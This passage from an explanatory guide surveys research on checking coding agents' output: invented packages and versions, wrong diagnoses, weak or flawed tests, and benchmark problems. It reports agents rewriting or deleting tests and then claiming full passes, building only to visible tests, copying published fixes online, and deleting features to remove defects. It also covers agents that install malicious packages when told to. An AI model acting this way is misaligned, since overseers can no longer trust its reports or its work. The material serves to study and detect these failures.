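PackMonitor, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, restricts a model to real package names as it writes. When the model begins a `pip install` command, PackMonitor blocks every token that could not lead to a name on a list of PyPI packages. The model can end the name only when it matches one on the list. This reduced the rate of invented names to zero for five small open models but made their answers 7% to 28% slower.

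The guarantee covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues did not test agents or files that list a project's packages. The method also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which users of a commercial model generally don't have. The list includes any name an attacker has registered, so the method does not block those packages.

A real package may still be useless for the task. Djire and colleagues compared the packages that eight small models recommended with the ten packages whose descriptions best matched each task. Only about 15% of the recommendations were among those ten. A model that cannot write invented names may instead recommend a real package that doesn't suit the task, such as `tabula`.

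Djire and colleagues also tried adding registry entries to the prompt, which reduced the average rate of invented package names from 29.7% to 18.1% but made seven of the eight models worse on JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues found that some models could recognise package names they had invented with 80% accuracy. A second model is less useful if it is closely related to the first. In Raj and Sahu's tests, a larger Llama model was given 85 jobs that the smaller one had failed, and 71 of them still ended with a flagged name.

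Packages need to be checked before installation, because an agent may install a malicious one and run its code hours before anyone reviews the finished patch. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents followed install instructions without questioning the package names, although the same models detected the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security prompt closed most of this gap when combined with a program that checked names, sources and versions before any code ran.

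The most practical arrangement is to let the agent install packages that the project already lists and have the harness stop at any new name. A person can then find the library's official website without relying on the agent's answer, and compare the install command there with the agent's. This catches `tabula`, even though that name passes a lookup and an age check. The check can still fail if the person trusts a fake site or an attacker has taken over the genuine package.

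### Invented version numbers

A model can also name a real package but invent its version number. This matters when someone asks which version to upgrade to, often because the installed one has a known security flaw. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* tested seven models on about 37,000 packages from companies' applications. Each model received a package's name and current version and had to recommend a version without access to a package registry. Sonatype sells software that makes such recommendations, and the study promotes that software, so the study's comparisons need more caution than its counts.

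In about one case in four, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a package version that did not exist. The best newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, did so in about one case in 16. Over the same period, models went from advising users to keep the current version in about 17% of cases to doing so in about 33%, so part of the improvement may come from caution rather than better knowledge.

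An invented version is the less dangerous error, because the install command fails and a stranger can't publish a new version of someone else's package without first taking over an account. Advice to keep the current version produces no error message. It was harmless in 93% to 95% of cases because that version had no known vulnerability, but the most cautious models each left 800 to 900 serious vulnerabilities in place. In 356 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both advised keeping a version with a serious known vulnerability.

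Sonatype also tested its lookup tool with the small, inexpensive GPT-5 Nano on 397 difficult packages. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%, compared with 32% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 without a tool. The researchers had chosen more than half of these packages because GPT-5 Nano had already invented versions for them, which makes its starting figure look worse. Because the larger models had no lookup tool, the test shows that current data helps, but not that the data has to come from Sonatype.

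The free command `pip index versions <package>` lists the versions of a package available on PyPI, which is enough to expose an invented version. To check advice to keep the current version, the agent or its user needs a vulnerability scanner, such as `pip-audit` for Python or `npm audit` for JavaScript, which compares a project's packages with a database of known flaws.

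## Checking the diagnosis behind a proposed fix

A patch can call the right version of a real package and still fix the wrong thing. Suppose a member of the tennis club has booked courts for 3 June and 10 June. The reminder email sent on 2 June has the wrong date, 10 June, because an earlier patch put the newest booking first in the list the email uses.

An agent asked to fix the email might blame time zones, a common cause of wrong dates. It adds code that converts every date to the club's local time, writes a test with a single booking, and sees the test pass. The code would make sense in a program with a time zone fault, but this member will still get the wrong date.

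### How an agent comes to repair the wrong thing

A model often settles on a cause or a fix after reading little more than the bug report. It then builds on that conclusion, and nothing in the agent's loop forces it to test the conclusion first.

A coding agent can find the right file without finding the cause of a bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that none of their 19 agents fixed, although each needed at most ten changed lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10. One of the bugs was in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which doubles a chart's resolution internally on high-resolution screens. The bug was that matplotlib saved the doubled number with the chart, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reopened the file, from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix was three lines that restored the original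 number before saving. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute such failures to the agents not fully understanding how the parts of a program work together.

### Tracing wrong patches to false claims

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, measured how often a wrong patch results from a false claim. They ran four open models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, on the same 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. They chose open models because companies usually hide the full reasoning of commercial ones.

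A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, first extracted individual claims from the reasoning in the 400 runs that could be checked against the task description, the original code or a library's documentation. It left out plans, questions and notes on progress. This produced 76,537 claims, an average of 191 per run, which covered only 18.5% of the reasoning text.

An agent built on the same model then gathered evidence on each claim. It could read the original code, run tests and open documentation, but it did not see the patch or its test results, so whether the patch worked could not influence its verdict. It refuted 11.2% of the claims. The researchers checked 896 of the refuted claims by hand and agreed with the agent on 86.3% of them, so at least 9.6% of all the claims were false. They did not search for false claims that the agent had missed.

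About 5.5% of the models' claims about the task requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of their claims about the existing code and 14.7% of their claims that a particular fix would work. Only one in nine of the confirmed false claims referred to the wrong thing or to something that didn't exist. Most described a real function incorrectly or overstated something true. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a function to validate a program's settings for Redis, a data store, on the assumption that the program would call it when loading those settings. The program called such functions only for the top-level sections of its settings, so the new check never ran.

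False claims also occurred in 96.7% of the successful runs. Sometimes the agent discovered the mistake later, and sometimes the patch did not depend on it. To find the claims that mattered, the researchers wrote a correction for each of the 188 wrong patches, then read the whole run for false claims that could have led to the defect. They found at least one in 127 cases, or about two-thirds. They linked only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs to a defect.

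In one task in the forum software NodeBB, the agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. The reasoning of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the question of whether upper and lower case should matter, with the answer "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

Finally, the researchers replayed each failed run up to the moment before submission, sent a message that corrected one false claim, and let the agent revise its patch. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), the agent repaired the linked defect. The two newer models did so every time. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches. Only 21 of the replays (11.5%) solved the whole task. In the others, the patch had further defects or the benchmark's tests did not cover the repaired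 behaviour. Correcting all the linked claims in a run at once solved the task in 22 of the 188 failed runs.

The researchers wrote these corrections after working out what was wrong with each patch. The replays therefore show that agents can use a correct diagnosis, but not that they could have found it. They are also weaker evidence that the false claims caused the defects than the paper suggests, because the correct information might have prompted the same repair even if the false claim had played no part. In the remaining 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim linked to a defect. Some of those defects arose during editing. For example, one agent planned to move a function to a new file but deleted it from the old one and never added it to the new one.

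### Why agreement between attempts is weak evidence

A user who doubts a diagnosis might run the agent again to see if it gives the same answer. *Confident and Wrong* tested how far such agreement can be trusted, using 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 1,000 of the runs, four models attempted every task five times. The other 750 tested additional instructions. Three of the models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, are from 2025, and the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is from 2026, so current agents probably fail less often.

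GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of the patches resolved the task. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. If each attempt had failed independently at GPT-5's average rate of 56%, this would have happened on only about three tasks (0.56⁵ ≈ 5.5% of 50). Most of its failures therefore depended on the task, and another try would not have fixed them.

Those 19 tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. The study infers a repeated misreading from the similarity of the five wrong patches for each task, which averaged 0.85 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for patches to different tasks. But patches for the same bug would be more alike even without a shared misreading, and the overlap in their text was only 0.27. The 68% is therefore a reliable measure of how many failures recurred in every attempt, but only indirect evidence of a shared misreading.

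The study describes one clear misreading of an issue. Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, silently converted one kind of data into another when a user added it to a table. The correct fix removed the conversion. In all five attempts, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way in all five of its attempts.

Using a different model helps only sometimes. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models each submitted five wrong patches, while on 16 tasks only one model did. If two models disagree about a cause, at least one is wrong and somebody should investigate, but agreement is much less informative.

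Asking the models to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing did little to improve results. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write and run a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%. A likely reason is that a model that has misread an issue will write a test based on the same misreading.

### Errors beyond the reach of error messages

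Some false beliefs are about the organisation that uses the software. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage orders, stock and staff. They had agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry out office tasks by writing and running code.

In one task, the agent had to write off LED boards with condensation damage. It invented a rule that boards with water damage must be stored in a fridge. It searched the company's records for a location called "fridge", found nothing, and assumed that somebody had already discarded the boards, but they were in the warehouse with all the others.

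If the agent had misspelled the name of a database field, Odoo would have returned an error. But a search for a location that doesn't exist is valid and returns an empty result. An empty result is evidence that something is missing only if the search would have found it had it been there. The agent could have searched for the boards themselves or listed every storage location.

In another task, the company allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo records each supplier's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names. This time the agent had understood the rule but wrote code that did not apply it, and again no error message appeared. The study used only 20 scenarios, so it illustrates how such errors happen but gives little evidence of how common they are.

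### Fixes for bugs that do not exist

The false claim can also be in the request, as when a bug report describes a problem that another programmer has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests or comments. The five models changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases. In a smaller, ten-task version of this experiment in *Confident and Wrong*, four models changed working code in 60% to 90% of runs.

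Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one made an unnecessary change.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6, % | GPT-5.4 mini, % |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5 | 63.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is absent | 19.5 | 11.5 |

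Asking the agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless it also had permission to leave the code unchanged. Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in about 80% of runs, with or without that permission, but without it the agent often edited the code anyway. More reasoning made no significant difference either.

Permission to make no changes can make an agent more likely to leave a partly fixed bug in place. The researchers tested this with 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a fix that did not work. Sonnet left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when also given permission to make no changes. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Sonnet left failed fixes alone about as often as successful ones. The two sets of tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that Sonnet's decision depended little on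 whether the existing fix worked.

Newer models can also make unnecessary changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked agents to review five correct pull requests and fix any problems, running each model five times on each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and removed the new feature in the other 5. The request's wording suggested that there were problems to find, and the agents could not compile the code or run tests. The sample was also very small, and Wynter's company sells a checking tool that the study evaluates. The study shows that a leading request can provoke needless changes, but it does not measure how often these models make them in normal use.

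A project's own files can mislead an agent too. Many projects include an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for coding agents, and these instructions can become outdated. In an experiment from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. It removed a median of 198 lines in these 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Adding one sentence that made agents follow the existing code prevented all such rewrites. Anthropic's Claude Code did not rewrite existing code even without that sentence.

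### Invented vulnerability reports at curl

Invented bugs also waste people's time. The curl project maintains a program for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and many other devices. In 2019, it began paying rewards for reports of real security flaws, and some people began to submit language model output without checking it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were worthless AI output. By early July, only about 5% of all submissions that year had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or up to 12 hours of work in total. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

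Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem by April 2026. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with AI help. Of these, 15% to 16% identified confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Many of the others described real bugs that were not security flaws.

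Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but it cannot explain why the number of reports doubled. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better models are the more likely explanation.

Many reports now include a working demonstration of the flaw that maintainers can run, but maintainers still have to check the conclusions. In May 2026, an analysis of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

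### A procedure for checking a diagnosis

1. Reproduce the failure before changing anything. For the tennis club, this means creating a test member with bookings on 3 and 10 June, running the reminder for 2 June and seeing the wrong date. The expected result should come from the person who reported the problem, because an agent that has misunderstood the report may choose the wrong one. If the failure doesn't appear, the agent needs explicit permission to stop and say so. To guard against half-finished fixes, it should first try every example in the report.

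2. Ask for the evidence behind the cause. Good evidence is a specific line of code together with output that shows it behaving as the agent claims. For the club, printing the list of bookings would show 10 June in first place, whereas nothing would support the time zone theory. Checking that the functions in an explanation exist is not enough, since most of the false claims that Wang and colleagues found were about real ones.

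A fluent explanation is poor evidence by itself that a diagnosis is correct. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from 2025 on questions about code in real projects. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained false statements, though there were only 15 questions. Words such as "probably" in an agent's reasoning often mark a guess that the agent never checked.

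Asking the agent whether it is sure also helps little. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent judges its earlier choice from the same premises and so may accept it again. In the paper's method, the agent lists the alternatives to each choice and plans how to check that choice against the requirements and the code before deciding whether to keep it.

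3. Predict what the fix should change. A time zone fault would normally move a date by a day at most, but the club's email was wrong by a week, which rules out that diagnosis before anyone writes code. If the order of the list is the cause, the fix should correct the emails to members with several bookings and leave the others as they were.

The prediction should include what must stay the same, because deleting a feature also removes its bugs. In 25 of Wynter's pull requests, the code broke a project rule or contained another planted defect. In 44 of 125 runs without the checking tool, Fable 5.1 removed the defects by deleting the new feature.

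The same cause may also have effects elsewhere. In one of these pull requests, a change to a function had broken four calls to it, but the tool reported only one. In four of five runs, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired only the reported call. Without the tool, Haiku repaired all four every time.

4. Remove the fix and confirm that the failure returns. The simplest way is to keep the new test, undo the rest of the patch and run the test again. The agent's test with a single booking would pass both with and without the time zone code, which shows that it never reproduced the member's problem. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests that failed before a fix and passed after it proved effective at filtering out wrong patches.

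If a patch contains several changes, removing them one at a time helps identify any that make no difference and may not belong in it. In the experiment with bugs that were already fixed, 47% of Sonnet's runs with unnecessary edits included a change that had no real effect on the program.

A patch that only hides the symptom can also pass this check. For example, an agent could stop the club's program from sending reminders to anyone with several bookings. The wrong date would disappear, and return when somebody removed the patch. Comparing the result with the prediction exposes the mistake, because these members should receive an email with the right date but would receive none.

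## Working out what passing tests show

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still write faulty code. The usual evidence that the code is correct is that every test passes, but this shows only that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs. How much more a reader can infer depends on which inputs the tests leave out, where the expected results came from, and which requirements have no test.

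### A wrong function that passes its tests

Suppose the tennis club wants its website to refuse a booking when another member already has the court. An agent writes this function, which compares two bookings in whole hours, and three tests for it.

```
def clashes(start, end, booked_start, booked_end):
    return (booked_start <= start < booked_end
            or booked_start < end <= booked_end)

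assert clashes(10, 12, 9, 11)      # begins during the other booking
assert clashes(8, 10, 9, 11)       # ends during it
assert not clashes(11, 12, 9, 11)  # begins when it ends
```

All three tests pass. Then a member asks for the court from 8 to 12, which someone else has already booked from 9 to 11. The new booking neither begins nor ends during the existing one, so the function returns `False` and the website accepts it. The correct condition is `start < booked_end and booked_start < end`.

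The tests run every line of the function, so its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. Many projects require a minimum coverage. Measuring coverage helps developers find code that no test has run, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests would catch a wrong result.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Tests in real projects have similar gaps. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns the Django command that opens a PostgreSQL database. The patch must supply the password through an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another, and this value must be text. The original test tried only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

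In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this case by strengthening the benchmark's tests. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the agents ranked in the top 30 at the end of 2025. A model first wrote tests for lines related to the fix that the original tests had not reached. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the correct fix, kept those that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

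The faulty versions contributed much more than the extra coverage. The model's first new tests caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and the tests aimed at faulty versions raised it to 251. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others, as the club's function does.

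In 53 of the 500 tasks, however, the new tests were too strict because they required some detail of the original programmer's fix that a correct patch didn't need. Yu and colleagues revised these tests before calculating the 20%. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, at least 15% of those that had passed.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Another way to judge a passing patch is to ask the project's maintainers whether they would merge it. In a March 2026 study, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) made that decision for 296 AI-written pull requests. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

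The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Reviewers disagree with one another, and they can be stricter than whoever made the original decision. The researchers therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided every merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the model scores 34 / 68 = 50%. All the human patches pass the benchmark's tests, so test scores need no such correction.

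On this scale, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones, which seems reasonable because they couldn't tell for certain which patches were AI-written.

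Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Better tests could have caught both problems. The maintainers rejected many other patches for poor code quality, which tests of behaviour don't measure.

The study has two important limits. Each agent had a single attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The researchers also found that merge rates had risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. That evidence is weak, because the difference was not significant when they counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

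### Requirements without a test

A reviewer may reject a patch that does exactly what the issue asked. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library that checks the structure of data, added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. The feature worked, but it changed a public format that other programs relied on, so the reviewer asked for an additional option instead.

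*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned review comments of this sort into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and a separate set for the reviewer's requirement, such as naming the unsupported data type in an error message. In the main experiment, four models received the requirement in writing along with the issue.

| Model | Patches that fixed the bug | Of these, broke the requirement | Share, % |
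|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 | 53.6 |
| All four | 644 | 221 | 34.3 |

Stating the requirement reduced the share of GPT-5.5's bug-fixing patches that broke it from 45% to 29.5%. But the three weaker models fixed fewer bugs when the requirement was stated, perhaps because they had more to process.

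The 34% does not apply to ordinary work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix could pass the first set of tests and fail the second. The result does show that a requirement written into the request still needs to be tested. For the club, such a requirement might be that existing members' bookings remain valid after the change.

### Tests that reject correct work

Correct code can also fail a test. One SWE-bench Verified task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails with an import error.

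OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

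OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage may not hold for the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark. A patch that fails a flawed task's tests can also still be wrong. The maintainers in the study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found the tests at fault for only one issue.

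OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some tests were too strict, and some were so weak that incomplete work passed.

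In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark, changing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. In 141 of these 480 changed or discarded tasks, the tests required something that the instructions never stated. One task was to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder's name when an application's own name was unreadable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, as instructed, but the test expected `Sample`. The researchers kept the test and added a sentence to the instructions. In 34 other tasks, the main problem was weak tests. One set of tests accepted a function for retrieving stored data that always returned a "not found" result.

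To check the reviewers' corrections, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the revised instructions alone. A correction was accepted only if this code passed the hidden tests. A team can check its own requirements the same way. If a competent programmer follows them and the code fails the tests, either the requirements or the tests need fixing.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and even the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Many earlier failures on this benchmark were therefore caused by flaws in the tasks. However, the solutions were public before these models were trained, so memorization may have raised the scores.

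### Tests that the agent wrote itself

Most projects have no hidden tests for a new feature, so the agent's own tests may be the only ones that cover it. These tests can repeat the agent's mistake, as its test of the club's season did. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition repairs the function for ordinary lists and tests it with an ordinary list. Asking for more tests may not help, because the agent can overlook the same condition in all of them.

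Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how much an agent's checks reveal about the bug it is trying to fix. GPT-5.6-sol worked on 110 tasks, and the researchers recorded each check it ran after its first edit, then repeated it on the original, faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code, so they gave no evidence that the bug was gone. In 24% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than this. For example, an agent might repair a function that writes dates in the wrong national format, then test only that the function returns text, which it did before the repair.

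The researchers also tried telling the agent whenever a check had passed on the faulty code. The share of runs that ended with only uninformative passes was 7.8 percentage points lower than when the agent got a general reminder to think about the evidence. The messages did not detectably increase the number of bugs fixed. Rerunning the new tests on the old code is still a quick check for someone deciding whether to accept a patch, since it took a median of 11 seconds per run.

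Even current agents' own tests predict little about whether their code will pass hidden tests. Wang and colleagues had agents extend features in stages, and in 73.8% of stages the agent's last test run passed. The new feature passed its hidden tests in 52.7% of these stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. The figure was only 24.5% when the agent had failed the previous stage and had not been told.

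Results were only somewhat better when tests were aimed at every stated requirement, with 54.9% of those stages passing the hidden tests. A test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had passed tests aimed at every requirement but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the result that the agent's code got wrong.

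Agents also tend to explain away failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. The agent had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Passing the project's existing tests is somewhat more informative, but it doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and looked at the first test run that passed. The patch was correct in 72% of cases when the agent had run the test file in which the hidden tests belong, compared with 60% when it had run other project tests or only a script of its own.

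A test can also be too weak to detect broken code. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes incoming mail. The graders then replaced the function with one that does nothing and returns 0. The tests still passed, because GPT-5.4 had chosen a case in which all the messages were already processed and 0 was the right answer. More generally, the agents in the study tested what a function should do but seldom what it should not do or should leave unchanged.

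Any reader who doubts a set of tests can use the same trick. They can break the function on purpose, for instance by making `clashes` always return `False`, and run the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't check much. The club's three tests would catch that change, though they miss a subtler error.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent that keeps working until its tests pass may change the tests instead of the program. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a set of failing tests. The agent rewrote one test that required a value to be exactly 5 so that it accepted almost any value. It removed another test after several failed repairs, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

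In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents for a reusable library. When the agents could see the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. They built too little of the library when they couldn't see the tests. An agent with access to the tests can therefore score higher without building what the user asked for.

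Agents have also found solutions online. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The researchers now restrict network access, restore the original test files, and run the final tests on a clean copy of the project with only the agent's patch applied.

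A project can adopt the last two measures with little effort. It also makes sense to list every existing test that a patch changes, skips or deletes, and to ask why in each case. Some changes are legitimate, because a new requirement can make an old expectation wrong.

### Stronger checks

**Tests by someone else.** A separate test author who has not seen the agent's code is less likely to repeat the agent's oversight. In *ExecCritic*, one agent wrote tests from the issue and the original code, and another repaired the program but could not alter the tests. When both used the same small open model, the repair agent resolved 57.3% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% without these tests. When the stronger GPT-5.6-sol wrote the tests, the repair agent resolved 65.3%.

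The small model's tests did harm because they were often wrong. For only 22.2% of the tasks, the model produced a test that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct fix. A wrong test can lead an agent to make a good patch worse. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also notes this danger. After Tao and colleagues trained both agents for their roles, the two agents together resolved 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without tests.

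Separation therefore helps only if the expected results are right. Before seeing any code, the club's treasurer could write down ten pairs of bookings and say which ones clash. It is better not to show the agent all ten. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which 22% of the patches that passed a set of generated tests failed hidden ones. When the model could revise its patches against the generated tests, more of them passed, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25%.

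If another program already does the job correctly, a computer can run the new code and this reference program on the same inputs and report every difference in output. This suits a rewrite or a change intended only to make a program faster. After a bug fix, the old version can serve as the reference for all cases the bug did not affect.

A patch that behaves differently from the original programmers' fix is not always wrong. Wu and colleagues discuss a comparison between the original fixes and 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Automatic comparison flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the fixes, including 215 that the wider tests had missed. Researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Often, nobody had specified what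 should happen where the two programs differed.

**Random inputs.** A computer can generate thousands of inputs that no author would think of, but it also needs a way to recognise a wrong answer. Without a reference program to compare against, a general rule may be enough. For example, swapping two bookings must not change whether they clash. The faulty function breaks this rule, since it returns `False` for 8 to 12 against 9 to 11 and `True` when they are swapped.

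If the club opens from 8 to 22, there are 15 possible times, 105 possible bookings and 105² = 11,025 ordered pairs. In 2,730 of these, or about 25%, one booking begins before the other and ends after it, and the rule fails. The chance that none of 20 random pairs reveals the error is about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. However, a function that always returned `False` would also satisfy the rule, so random tests should supplement the treasurer's examples and not replace them.

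The largest study of random inputs that Wu and colleagues describe tested patches from older Java repair programs by comparing their output with that of the correct version. Random tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were mistaken, and the other six flags were false alarms. One cause of the false alarms was inputs that the function was never meant to accept.

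**Machine-checked proof.** A proof can cover every permitted input, including those that no test tries. Somebody first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. The specification for `clashes` could require it to return `True` exactly when the two bookings share some moment. No valid proof exists for the agent's version, because it violates the specification in the case of 8 to 12. The corrected version has a proof that holds for all opening hours.

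The proof guarantees only that the function meets the specification. If the agent itself had written a specification that required `True` exactly when the new booking begins or ends during the existing one, the faulty function would have met it, and the proof checker would have accepted the proof. Someone who knows the club's rules therefore has to read the specification, though they can leave the proof to the checker.

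The proof also covers only the function. It does not show that the website calls `clashes` before it saves a booking, or that it handles two members who press the button at the same moment. The same limit applies to CompCert, a compiler that translates the language C into machine code. Its developers proved most of the translation correct. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested it and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. All the wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover. The other compilers all had errors in the stages of translation that CompCert's proof covered.

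## Judging the structure of the code

A function can meet its specification and still make the next change harder, as the tennis club's second calculation of the fee total did. Programmers call this technical debt, meaning a shortcut that saves time now but slows down later changes until somebody repairs it.

Much of the writing about AI assistants and technical debt rests on indirect evidence. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 sources, of which 73 were blogs, industry reports and other non-academic material. The most frequent complaints were untidy code, weak design and poor documentation, and the researchers found no standard benchmark for measuring any of these. They cite the company GitClear's analysis of 211 million lines of code, covering 2020 to 2024, in which copied code outpaced reused code for the first time. That trend alone can't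 show that AI tools caused the change.

### How an early choice becomes expensive

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents build programs in steps and extend their own code each time. One of the programs is a tool that searches source code, and the requirements for it arrive in five steps:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a formula for a set of texts, such as "any four digits").
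2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
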